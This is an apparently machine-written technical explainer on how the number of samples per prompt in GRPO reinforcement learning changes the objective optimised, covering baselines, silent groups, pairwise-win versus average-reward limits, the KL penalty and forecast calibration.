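# How the number of samples per prompt changes what group-relative reinforcement learning optimises

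## What is the group size, and why is it usually thought to affect only noise?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for language models. It samples several answers to each question from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model so that answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The group size, written G (or K, N or M in some papers), is the number of answers per question in one update. Developers fix it before training starts, often at 8 or 16. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that developers choose it more by convention than by calculation.

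Most explanations treat group size as a trade-off between computation and noise. More answers take longer to generate, but they give a steadier estimate of the same quantity. This is exactly true under a few simple conditions, but the original GRPO does not meet them.

### From a prompt to an update

A *prompt* is the text given to the model, such as a maths problem. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and sampling one token after another produces a response, usually some reasoning followed by an answer. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses. Researchers call the model's probability distribution over responses the *policy*, and one sampled response a *rollout*. The *reward* is the number assigned to a rollout. In mathematics, a checking program typically gives 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

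Training aims to raise the expected reward: the average over all the responses the policy could give, weighted by their probabilities. To do that, the program needs the gradient, the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters so that this average rises fastest. It cannot get the gradient by differentiating the checker, since a program that compares two answers has no slope. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, goes round the obstacle with a piece of school calculus. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so for a response y with reward r(y) and probability π(y),

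gradient of expected reward = average of r(y) × ∇log π(y).

Here ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes response y more probable. The right-hand side, called the *policy gradient*, is an average over responses that the policy produces, so the program can estimate it by sampling a few.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the task, but it makes each update push strongly towards whichever responses were sampled. To reduce this noise, we subtract a *baseline*, a guess at the expected reward, and multiply by the difference instead. This difference is called the *advantage*, and it determines how strongly an update raises or lowers the probability of a response.

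For example, suppose a model has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of answering a particular question correctly, and is right half the time. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. With rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong and no baseline, a right answer contributes 1 × 0.5 and a wrong one contributes nothing, so the update is either 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, a right answer contributes 0.5 × 0.5 and a wrong one (−0.5) × (−0.5), so the update is always 0.25. The baseline has removed the noise without changing the average. In real models some noise always remains, but the same principle applies.

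Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, because probabilities sum to one and a push of equal strength on every response therefore cancels out. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states that this argument requires a baseline that may depend on the prompt but not on the response whose reward it is subtracted from.

### From a critic to a group average

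Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, learns its baseline with a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which DeepSeek introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. It is also hard to train to predict well at every earlier token, since the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

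GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) argues that this has an advantage besides saving resources. All the responses in a group answer the same question, so comparing them cancels out its difficulty, which a critic would have to estimate and might get wrong. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question.

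If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, with mean m and standard deviation sd, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / sd.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, specify that the standard deviation divides by G, not G − 1, and that the advantage is zero when all the rewards are equal and the formula would give 0/0. Every token of a response receives the same advantage.

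GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, divides each response's contribution by the response's length, and penalises drift from a *reference policy*, a fixed copy of the model from before training. The group size affects GRPO mainly through the advantage, which two closely related methods compute differently.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Dr. GRPO removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation, which leaves the mean-centred advantage rᵢ − m. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is an estimator from 2019 that *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to training on human preferences. RLOO compares each reward with the mean of the other G − 1 rewards.

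Take a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. For rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The three formulas give:

| Rewards | Response | Original GRPO | Mean-centred (Dr. GRPO) | Leave-one-out (RLOO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | right | +1 | +0.5 | +0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | wrong | −1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | right | +1.73 | +0.75 | +1 |
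| 1, 0, 0, 0 | wrong | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

All three formulas give a success more weight when it is the only one in its group. The leave-one-out values are 4/3 times the mean-centred values in both groups, and a constant factor like this does no harm. Bay and Yearick and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* both prove that the factor is G/(G − 1) in general, whatever the rewards. The original GRPO values are 2 times the mean-centred values in the even group but 2.31 times in the lopsided one, and a factor that changes from group to group can do harm.

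### Noise, scale and direction

The update is random because the program samples responses at random. The *expected update* is its average over all the groups of responses the policy could have produced. Raising G might reduce noise, which is the scatter of single updates around this average. It might change the scale of the expected update, making it longer or shorter without changing its direction. Or it might change the direction, so that training moves the policy toward different behaviour. Developers can compensate for noise by averaging over more prompts and for scale by changing the learning rate, which sets the step size, but neither adjustment corrects a change of direction.

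A batch mixes many prompts, so a factor counts as a mere change of scale only when every prompt shares it. If a larger group doubles one prompt's contribution and leaves another's unchanged, neither contribution changes direction, but their sum does.

If the expected update is the gradient of some function, that function is the *objective*, the quantity that training actually increases, whether or not its designers intended it. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, observe that designers typically justify their choice of advantage as a way to reduce variance, or noise. They then prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, common choices of advantage produce different objectives. A formula chosen to reduce noise can therefore change what the model learns to do. Whether G can also change the objective depends on the formula used for the advantage.

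### Where the usual view is exactly right

Suppose that the reward of a response depends on that response alone, that the G responses are independent draws from the current policy, and that the program only mean-centres. Split the mean into the response's own share and everyone else's:

rᵢ − m = (1 − 1/G) × rᵢ − (1/G) × (sum of the other rewards).

Now multiply by ∇log π(yᵢ) and average. The other rewards come from separate draws and carry no information about response i, so they are a legitimate baseline and their term averages to zero. What remains is

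expected update = (1 − 1/G) × gradient of expected reward.

The factor is 0.5 at G = 2, 0.875 at G = 8 and 0.984 at G = 64. Because it is the same for every prompt, it changes the size of the expected gradient but not its direction, and the objective is the expected reward at every G.

The shortfall of 1/G arises because each response's reward is included in its own baseline and so partly cancels itself. RLOO leaves the response's own reward out of the baseline, which makes its estimate exactly unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The appendix of *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* is slightly imprecise here. It proves that a baseline adds no bias if it does not depend on the response, but then uses the full group mean, which does. The rescaling to RLOO a few lines later corrects the argument.

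The one-parameter model illustrates the factor. With G = 2 and a policy that is right half the time, half of all groups contain one right and one wrong answer, and mean-centring gives each of these groups an update of 0.25. In the other half, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the update is 0. The average update is therefore 0.125, which is half of the true gradient of 0.25.

Vojnovic and Yun derive the same factor of 1 − 1/G for the reward part of GRPO's objective when the division by the standard deviation is removed, but this factor does not shrink the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Small groups therefore make the penalty heavier relative to the reward. DeepSeek's penalty coefficient of 0.04 would act like 0.08 at G = 2 and like 0.041 at G = 64. Changing the learning rate cannot undo this, because it rescales both parts together. The problem does not arise with RLOO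 or when there is no penalty, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many training programs for reasoning models have switched the penalty off.

Zhou and colleagues develop the usual view most fully. They rewrite the leave-one-out update as an average over pairs of responses. Each pair contributes half the product of the difference between its two rewards and the difference between its two ∇log π vectors, and the expected value of this contribution is the true gradient. A group of 2 contains one pair, a group of 8 contains 28, and a group of 64 contains 2,016. Having more pairs makes the average less noisy but doesn't change its expected value.

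From there they work out the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the update and the true gradient. With B prompts in a batch and G responses to each, it behaves like

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²).

The constant c₁ reflects how much the gradient differs between prompts, c₂ reflects the noise that would remain even with a perfect baseline, and c₃ reflects the extra noise from using a sampled average as the baseline. If the total number of responses, B × G, is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Increasing G then raises the c₁ term and lowers the c₃ term. The best compromise is G = √(c₃/c₁), which does not depend on the total number of responses.

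They also measured the error directly, on 500 arithmetic questions with Qwen models of half a billion parameters. At G = 8, the group-mean version already came close to an ideal version that used the policy's true average reward, and at 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable. In this analysis, group size matters only for how to allocate a sampling budget. But the main analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and its conclusion that G doesn't change the direction depends on that omission.

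### Silent groups

The *pass rate* of a prompt, written p, is the probability that one sampled response is correct. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for independent samples. A prompt with a pass rate of 5% has a pass@8 of 34% and a pass@16 of 56%.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing. Bay and Yearick call such a group *silent*. If there is a penalty term, it alone still moves the model, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. With right-or-wrong rewards a group falls silent if every response is right or every response is wrong, so the probability is

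p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For p = 0.05, the chance that the responses are all right or all wrong is 0.905 at G = 2, 0.663 at G = 8 and 0.440 at G = 16. On a prompt this hard, the chance that they are all right is negligible, so the chance of a usable group is almost equal to pass@G, the chance that at least one response is right.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems whose pass rates come from 64 attempts at each by the model Llama-3.1-8B:

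| G | Silent, p = 0.05 | Silent, p = 0.5 | Silent, Big-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.5% | 12.5% | 59% |
| 8 | 66.3% | 0.8% | 44% |
| 16 | 44.0% | below 0.01% | 32% |
| 64 | 3.8% | practically 0 | 17% |

Drawing groups of 8 directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula fits. Bay and Yearick describe 11.2% of the problems as silent at any group size, because the model either never or always solved them. That figure is probably too high, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row more often than not, and a large enough group would sometimes include a success.

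Silent groups cause problems in practice. Verma describes a first run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model. A later run, on a model with 32 billion parameters, looked so unsuccessful that the decision to stop it had already been made. Reward and loss were both zero in 70% of its steps, but the model was learning steadily from the mixed groups in the other steps.

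Under mean-centring, small groups do not reduce the relative weight of hard prompts, so they do not change what the model learns. In the one-parameter model with p = 0.05, the true gradient is 0.0475. With the leave-one-out form, which removes the factor 1 − 1/G, only 9.5% of groups are usable at G = 2, but each of these gives an update of 0.5. At G = 16, some 56% are usable, with an average update of about 0.085. Both products come to 0.0475. Small groups therefore produce the same average update through rarer, larger steps. The difference is strictly noise, though it can ruin a short run.

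### Two ways out of the exact case

This balance requires that a usable group can give a larger update when usable groups are rare. Dividing by the group's standard deviation interferes with that. The standard deviation is computed from the same few rewards, and its typical value depends on both G and the pass rate, so the division no longer scales all prompts by the same factor. At G = 2, it turns every pair of unequal rewards into +1 and −1, which preserves only which response did better. With right-or-wrong rewards, it makes the weight of a hard prompt depend on the group size. Bay and Yearick even call the division the only step in GRPO's advantage that changes the objective.

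Group size can also affect more than noise, even without the division. Some training schemes let a response's reward depend on the rest of its group, for example by adding a bonus for an answer that no other response gave. The other rewards then carry information about response i, so their term in the derivation need not average to zero. The same answer can also receive a different reward as G changes, since an answer that is unique among two responses may not be unique among sixteen.

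## What does GRPO optimise with two samples, and what with very many?

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes GRPO hard to analyse except at the two extremes of group size. Vojnovic and Yun analysed groups of two, the smallest that allow a comparison, and the limit as the group grows without bound. With two samples, GRPO favours responses that often beat other responses, while with very many it favours responses with a high average reward. These are usually, though not always, the same responses.

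GRPO samples each group of G responses from the *old policy*, the version of the model that generated the current batch, and then updates a new policy that starts as a copy of it. It multiplies each response's advantage by the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This turns an average over the old policy's responses into an average over the new policy's. The *reward term*, the part of the formula that concerns rewards, is therefore the average advantage of a response drawn from the new policy, computed within a group whose other G − 1 responses come from the old policy.

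### Two samples: how often a response wins

With two rewards, r₁ and r₂, each lies |r₁ − r₂|/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also |r₁ − r₂|/2. Dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation therefore gives +1 for the higher reward and −1 for the lower, or 0 for both if they tie. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same update as rewards of 100 and 0.

Averaging these values gives the reward term at G = 2:

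probability that the new policy's response beats the old policy's − probability that it loses.

Suppose the old policy's responses get reward 0 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.2. A response with reward 1 beats the other sample with probability 0.5 and loses to it with probability 0.2, so its expected advantage is +0.3 and training encourages it. Mean-centring alone would discourage the same response, because its reward is below the average of 2.3.

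When the new policy equals the old one, it is as likely to win as to lose, so the term is zero however good or bad the policy is. Only the term's slope matters, because it shows how to change the policy so that it wins more often than it loses against the current one.

A contest of this kind is a known training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a scoring model to people's comparisons of responses and then maximises the score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training on the comparisons directly. Its preference model takes two responses and predicts the probability P that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The method looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If a tie counts as half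 a win, GRPO's reward term at G = 2 is 2P − 1. Vojnovic and Yun conclude that the two methods share a reward term, apart from unimportant constants.

GRPO with two samples (G = 2) resembles Nash learning only in part. In Nash learning, a response that 51% of people prefer gets a reward of 0.51, and one that 99% prefer gets 0.99. GRPO often takes its rewards from a scoring model that always gives the same response the same score. The higher-scoring response then wins every comparison, so a 51% preference counts as much as a 99% one. GRPO with two samples reflects the strength of a preference only if a response's score varies from one scoring to the next.

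The opponents also differ. GRPO always plays against a recent copy of itself, whereas the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. In their text-summarisation experiment, a large language model judge preferred summaries from a version that blended in a little of the reference policy to those from pure self-play 59% of the time. They had not tuned the methods separately, so this is only weak evidence that self-play is worse. Other researchers have claimed that two-sample GRPO is equivalent to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

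### Two samples may have no objective at all

When samples are scored against others from the same changing policy, training need not be gradient ascent on any fixed objective. In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) studied a relative of GRPO that computes advantages with exponentials of the rewards. They proved that with two samples and three reward levels, its expected update is generally not the gradient of any function. Their test for whether an update is a gradient also works for GRPO.

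Let the low, middle and high rewards have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. At G = 2 the expected advantages are:

- low: −(p₂ + p₃)
- middle: p₁ − p₃
- high: p₁ + p₂

The probabilities sum to one, so only p₁ and p₂ can vary freely, and we need only each advantage minus that of the high reward. This difference is −1 − p₂ for the low reward and p₁ − 1 for the middle one. If the two differences were the slopes of a single function of p₁ and p₂, the first would change with p₂ at the same rate as the second changes with p₁. But the first falls by 1 for each unit of p₂ and the second rises by 1 for each unit of p₁, so no such function exists. With only two reward levels, such a function does exist, because the pass rate is the only free variable and any slope in one variable is the slope of some function.

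When rewards are random, pairwise preferences can even be cyclic. Munos and colleagues give an example adapted from a classic dice puzzle, in which three kinds of response draw their rewards at random from the sets {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. Each kind earns 5 on average, so maximising expected reward favours none of them. But in pairwise comparisons, the first kind beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 5 cases out of 9. Whichever kind the policy currently favours, GRPO with two samples therefore creates an incentive to shift towards another.

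### Very many samples: how large the reward is

As the group grows, its mean and standard deviation settle down to those of the old policy. The divisor stops being random, and the reward term becomes

(expected reward of the new policy − expected reward of the old policy) / standard deviation of the old policy's reward.

With very many samples, the size of a reward matters, not just its rank. In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 10, the standard deviation is 3.87, so a response with reward 1 has an advantage of (1 − 2.3)/3.87, or −0.34. At G = 2, the same response has an expected advantage of +0.3. The response with reward 10 has the highest expected advantage in both cases. When each response always earns the same reward, the number of samples therefore affects how the policy changes during training more than which response it ends up favouring.

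For a single prompt, the divisor in this limit is one positive number shared by every response. The expected update therefore points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, as it does with mean-centring alone. The divisor affects the size of the update and changes as the policy changes.

For rewards that depend on the group, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) reports that the distortion from normalisation has no closed formula for groups of more than two samples and does not change steadily as the group grows.

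### The penalty that holds the policy back

Without a penalty, the reward term would push the policy towards producing only the outputs it favours. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy counteracts this, so the final policy depends on both terms.

For each sampled response, let u be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the new policy. The penalty is

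D = u − log u − 1,

multiplied by a constant β. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Averaged over the policy's own responses, D equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(policy, reference), the standard measure of drift in RLHF. The divergence between two distributions depends on their order, so KL(reference, policy) is a different quantity.

However, the training program uses only the slope of D. It computes that slope with the sampled responses held fixed, ignoring that a changed policy would produce different responses. Vojnovic and Yun show that the resulting update reduces KL(reference, policy) instead. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the same result and describe the penalty's effect as incidental. Both papers call KL(reference, policy) the "reverse" divergence, but *A Comedy of Estimators*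 (2025) and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) use that name for KL(policy, reference), so it is safer to check the order of the arguments than to rely on the name.

KL(policy, reference) is large when the policy often produces something the reference almost never would, whereas KL(reference, policy) is large when the policy abandons something the reference often produces. GRPO's penalty takes the second form, so it discourages removing old answers more than adding new ones.

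### Where training comes to rest

Vojnovic and Yun look for *stationary policies*, which another round of training would leave unchanged. They ignore clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a probability. This is reasonable at a stationary policy, where the old and new probabilities are equal and clipping has no effect. It is less reasonable earlier in training, when a program takes several large steps on one batch.

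At a stationary policy, every response that survives satisfies

final probability = reference probability / (1 − A/β),

where A is the expected advantage of that response in a group whose other members come from the same policy. (Vojnovic and Yun also subtract the average of A over all responses, but this is zero, because the advantages in every group sum to zero.) The denominator must be positive, so no surviving response can have an expected advantage of β or more. RLHF instead multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward.

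Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the better one always earns a higher reward. Let q be the better answer's probability under the reference policy and x its final probability.

With two samples, the better answer wins whenever the other sample is the worse answer, so A = 1 − x. Substituting this and rearranging gives β(x − q) = x(1 − x), whose solution is

x = ½ × [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)].

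In the large-group limit, the standard deviation is the reward gap times √(x(1 − x)), and the better answer lies (1 − x) times the gap above the mean. The gap cancels, leaving A = √((1 − x)/x). The balance becomes β(x − q) = √(x(1 − x)), and

x = [1 + 2β²q + √(1 + 4β²q(1 − q))] / [2(1 + β²)].

DeepSeek used a β of 0.04, which was also the default in Hugging Face's training library TRL when Vojnovic and Yun wrote. With this β and a reference probability of 0.3, the better answer's final probability is about 0.972 for G = 2 and 0.999 in the limit of large G. Both strongly favour the better answer, but the worse answer has a probability of 2.8% for G = 2 and 0.08% in the limit, a ratio of about 35.

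The better answer's final probability depends little on the reference policy, provided the reference policy sometimes gives that answer. It is at least 1 − β for groups of two and at least 1/(1 + β²) in the limit of very large groups, which are 0.96 and 0.998 with β = 0.04. Even if the reference policy gives the better answer only once in a thousand attempts, its final probability is at least 0.96. If the reference policy never gives the better answer, the trained policy never does either.

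### Noisy rewards change the large-group formula

If the same answer can receive different rewards, perhaps because the judge is inconsistent, the formula for two samples still holds with β replaced by β/γ. Here γ, which Vojnovic and Yun call the confidence margin, is the probability that the better answer wins a comparison minus the probability that it loses. A smaller margin has the same effect as a larger penalty and keeps the policy closer to the reference.

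Their large-group formula, however, includes only the gap between the two answers' average rewards in the standard deviation and leaves out the variation in reward within each answer. They conclude that in this limit the result depends only on β, the reference policy and which answer has the higher expected reward. This is true only if each answer always receives the same reward.

For instance, suppose a judge approves the better answer 60% of the time and the worse one 40%, with a reward of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. The better answer then wins with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and loses with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so γ = 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2. With β = 0.04 and a reference probability of 0.3, its final probability is 0.87 for G = 2. The published large-group formula gives 0.999. With the judge's inconsistency included, the standard deviation is about 0.49 and the final probability is 0.93. Larger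 groups still favour the better answer more strongly, but by much less than the published formula implies.

### Changing the penalty can matter more than changing the group

Vojnovic and Yun also consider GRPO with the intended divergence, KL(policy, reference). With two samples and fixed rewards, the odds of the better answer would equal its odds under the reference policy multiplied by e^(1/β). At β = 0.04 this factor is e²⁵, about 72 billion, so the worse answer's probability would be roughly 3 in 100 billion, compared with 2.8% under GRPO's actual penalty. Changing the penalty has a far greater effect here than going from two samples to infinitely many.

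In the large-group limit, the intended penalty may fail to keep the policy from becoming certain. As the policy approaches certainty, the standard deviation approaches zero, and dividing by it strengthens the reward term faster than the penalty grows. For small β, the policy converges to always giving the better answer. For large β, Vojnovic and Yun find two stationary values and describe both as maxima, but the slope they derive implies that only the lower one is stable. The upper one is a threshold above which the policy converges to certainty. With a reference probability of 0.3, neither value exists until β exceeds about 1.08, 27 times DeepSeek's original constant.

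These formulas treat a whole response as a single choice. Implementations compute the penalty token by token, and Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient is not the exact gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. The formulas are therefore more reliable for predicting which way the policy moves than for predicting the percentages a large model will reach.

They also do not describe every current method called GRPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a mean-centred advantage and a penalty corrected so that its slope matches that of the intended divergence. DeepSeek says it corrected the penalty because the original gave unlimited weight to tokens the policy had almost stopped producing, which made training unstable. Vojnovic and Yun had shown that the two changes together restore the RLHF objective. Group size then affects only the balance between reward and penalty,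 through the factor 1 − 1/G.

### An example in which group size reverses the preference

When rewards are fixed, GRPO ends up favouring the same answer with two samples as with very many, but when rewards are random, it can favour opposite answers. The following hypothetical example shows this.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in two ways. The safe response always earns a reward of 1. The gamble earns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The gamble has the higher average reward, 2, but the safe response beats it four times out of five.

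Suppose the policy almost always gambles, so that when it does produce a safe response, the other G − 1 responses in the group are gambles. If k of them earn 10, the group's mean reward is (1 + 10k)/G and its mean squared reward is (1 + 100k)/G. The standard deviation follows from these two means, which gives the safe response's advantage for each k. Its expected advantage is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each k.

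| G | Chance that no gamble pays | Safe response, original GRPO | Safe response, mean-centring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | +0.60 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 51% | +0.63 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 21% | +0.31 | −0.88 |
| 16 | 3.5% | −0.08 | −0.94 |
| 32 | 0.1% | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| no limit | 0% | −0.25 | −1.00 |

The gamble's expected advantage is close to zero in every row, because nearly all the responses are gambles. Training therefore moves the model towards the safe response when the number in the third column is positive, and away from it when the number is negative. The sign changes between G = 13 and G = 14, so with the same model, prompt and rewards, training with groups of 8 would push the model in the opposite direction from training with groups of 16. With mean-centring alone, both group sizes would push it towards the gamble.

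The reversal comes from groups in which no gamble succeeds. In such a group, the safe response is the only one with a reward above zero, and its advantage is √(G − 1). At G = 8, this advantage is 2.65 and these groups make up 21% of the total, so they contribute +0.55 to the safe response's average advantage, while the other groups contribute −0.25. At G = 16, the advantage rises to 3.87, but only 3.5% of groups are like this, so they contribute just +0.14. The other groups contribute −0.22, which makes the average negative.

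### The starting policy can decide the outcome

Now start from the other side, with a policy that almost always gives the safe response. A rare gamble appears in a group where every other reward is 1. Let its reward differ from theirs by d. The group's mean moves by d/G, so the gamble lies d(1 − 1/G) from the mean. The standard deviation is |d| × √(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other cancels d and leaves

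+√(G − 1) if the gamble pays, −√(G − 1) if it does not.

When one response in a group of G gets a different reward from the others, and the others all get the same reward, its advantage is √(G − 1) if its reward is higher and −√(G − 1) if it is lower. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so a winning reward of 10 counts the same as a reward of a million. If a single response gambles and wins one time in five, its expected advantage is (0.2 − 0.8) × √(G − 1), which is −0.6 at G = 2, −1.6 at G = 8 and −2.3 at G = 16. If gambles are rare enough that a group almost never contains more than one, training discourages them at every finite group size, and more strongly in larger groups.

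This is consistent with the large-group limit, in which GRPO should favour the gamble for its higher average, because that limit assumes each group contains many examples of everything the policy does. For rare gambles, the expected advantage turns positive only when a group contains about seven of them on average. If the policy gambles 1% of the time, that requires a group of roughly 700.

At G = 16, then, a policy will continue to produce mostly whichever response it already gives more often, the gamble or the safe one. At G = 2, training favours the safe response however often the policy gambles, because the safe response wins four comparisons out of five.

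With the penalty, G = 2 and the large-group limit still favour different actions. If the reference policy plays safe 30% of the time and gambles 70%, and β = 0.04, the stationary condition gives a final policy that plays safe about 95% of the time at G = 2 but gambles about 96% of the time in the large-group limit. This calculation includes the gamble's randomness in the standard deviation.

The example only works if the model cannot tell which gambles will pay. If the successful ones differ in a way the model can learn, training can favour them, and a response that reliably earns 10 is best at any group size. But a model cannot always adjust the probability of each response separately. Munos and colleagues give a case with three responses, where the policy must either choose the middle one or mix the other two, choosing the worst exactly twice as often as the best. The mixture has the higher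 expected score, but the middle response beats it slightly more than half the time.

### When winning often and earning more are the same

This reversal cannot happen within a prompt when rewards are only right or wrong. If one kind of response is right with probability a and another with probability b, the first wins with probability a(1 − b) and loses with probability b(1 − a). The difference is a − b, which is also the difference in average reward. The reversal requires at least three reward levels, so it can happen only with graded rewards, such as marks out of ten, partial credit or scores from a reward model.

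Even with graded rewards, G = 2 and the large-group limit nearly agree if the noise is symmetric, equally large for every response, and large compared with the gaps in quality. Suppose a judge's marks scatter around each response's true quality in a bell curve. For such small gaps, the better response's margin of wins over losses is almost proportional to the gap. At a gap of half a standard deviation, the better response wins 64% of comparisons, for a margin of 0.28. At half that gap, the margin is 0.14. The noise restores the information about size that taking the sign would otherwise discard.

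The problem arises when rewards are skewed, so that a response usually does slightly better but occasionally much worse, or the reverse. A coding assistant might save a minute on most tasks and delete a user's files on a few. Counting wins favours that assistant, but averaging does not if the reward reflects the damage. Counting wins does help when a judge sometimes gives an absurdly high mark, because only the order of the marks matters and so that mark can't dominate an update.

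### Forecasts show the cost of ignoring size

Forecasting has this kind of skew. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of an event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. This rule gives honest forecasts the highest average reward, but it punishes confident mistakes severely.

If an event has a true probability of 70% and the two sampled forecasts are 70% and 99%, the overconfident 99% forecast earns more whenever the event happens. It therefore wins 70% of the time, although its average reward is lower (−1.39 compared with −0.61). At G = 2, GRPO's update depends on which forecast earns more but not on the size of the difference, so it pushes the forecast to the extreme.

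Bereket and Leskovec found this overconfidence in practice. They trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, using four responses per prompt. With the original GRPO, the model's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 29 percentage points on average. When they removed the division by the standard deviation, the difference was under 4 points. In a simulation with known probabilities, the difference was 24 points with the division and 0.2 without it. Accuracy was almost identical in every comparison, so a developer who checked only whether forecasts fell on the right side of 50% would have missed the problem.

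Larger groups would not fix this overconfidence. Vojnovic and Yun's large-group limit assumes that each response receives its own independent reward, but here one outcome determines the rewards of the whole group. GRPO therefore divides by a different standard deviation depending on whether the event happens. As forecasts rise above 50%, rewards become more spread out in groups where the event does not happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Adding samples only makes the estimates of these two standard deviations more precise.

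*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast world events, extends the argument to questions with several possible outcomes. The distortion from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards disappears only if that standard deviation is the same for every outcome. Otherwise, it can make forecasts too confident or too cautious, or shift probability from one outcome to another. *AlphaBet* still subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

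### When comparisons are all there is

The argument for optimising average reward assumes that the sizes of rewards are meaningful. But people who compare two responses show which one they prefer, not by how much, so a reward model trained on their choices has to infer how strong each preference is.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much average satisfaction such training can lose when people disagree, by comparing the best achievable average with what each method delivers in the worst case. Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons do not fully reveal how strongly people feel. Nash learning achieves the smallest worst-case loss they prove possible. Standard RLHF can lose about twice as much, even without a penalty for leaving the reference policy. When the policy must stay close to the reference, RLHF's loss can grow exponentially with how sharply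 people's choices respond to differences in quality.

This is an argument for optimising wins when comparisons are the only data, but it only partly supports GRPO with two samples. The guarantee depends on how often people prefer each response. A scoring model that gives each response a fixed score turns a narrow majority into a certain win, and GRPO at G = 2 then discards the margin the model had learned.

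Developers can also choose whether to emphasise wins or average reward without changing the group size. A baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a study of long-form writing, compares every pair of responses in a group and uses each response's share of wins as its reward. This keeps the emphasis on winning in groups of any size, while mean-centring alone keeps it on average reward.

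## With right-or-wrong rewards, how does group size change the weight of hard prompts?

When rewards are only right or wrong, GRPO pushes each prompt's pass rate upwards at any group size. But a model answers every prompt with the same parameters, so how hard GRPO pushes on one prompt compared with another also matters. The *prompt weight*, which measures this, is the factor by which the expected update multiplies the gradient of a prompt's pass rate.

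With mean-centring alone, every prompt has weight 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but all prompts still have equal weight in groups of two or three. In larger groups, the weight depends on the pass rate as well as the group size, and GRPO gives the same extra weight to prompts that the model almost always fails and prompts that it almost always solves.

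### Calculating the weight exactly

Davis and Recht proved a theorem for any method in which a response's advantage depends only on whether it is right and how many of the other responses are right. The calculation assumes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and it leaves out the penalty and the division by response length.

For any one response in a group of G, let s be the number of right answers among the other G − 1. If the response is right, the group has s + 1 right answers and GRPO's advantage for it is √((G − 1 − s)/(s + 1)). If it is wrong, the group has s right answers and the advantage is −√(s/(G − s)).

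Now hold s fixed and average over what the chosen response might be. The average of ∇log π over all responses, counting only the right ones, is ∇p, the gradient of the pass rate. Counting only the wrong ones gives −∇p, because the chance of a wrong answer falls exactly as fast as the chance of a right one rises. The two cases therefore add up to ∇p times the gap between the two advantages:

c(s) = √((G − 1 − s)/(s + 1)) + √(s/(G − s)).

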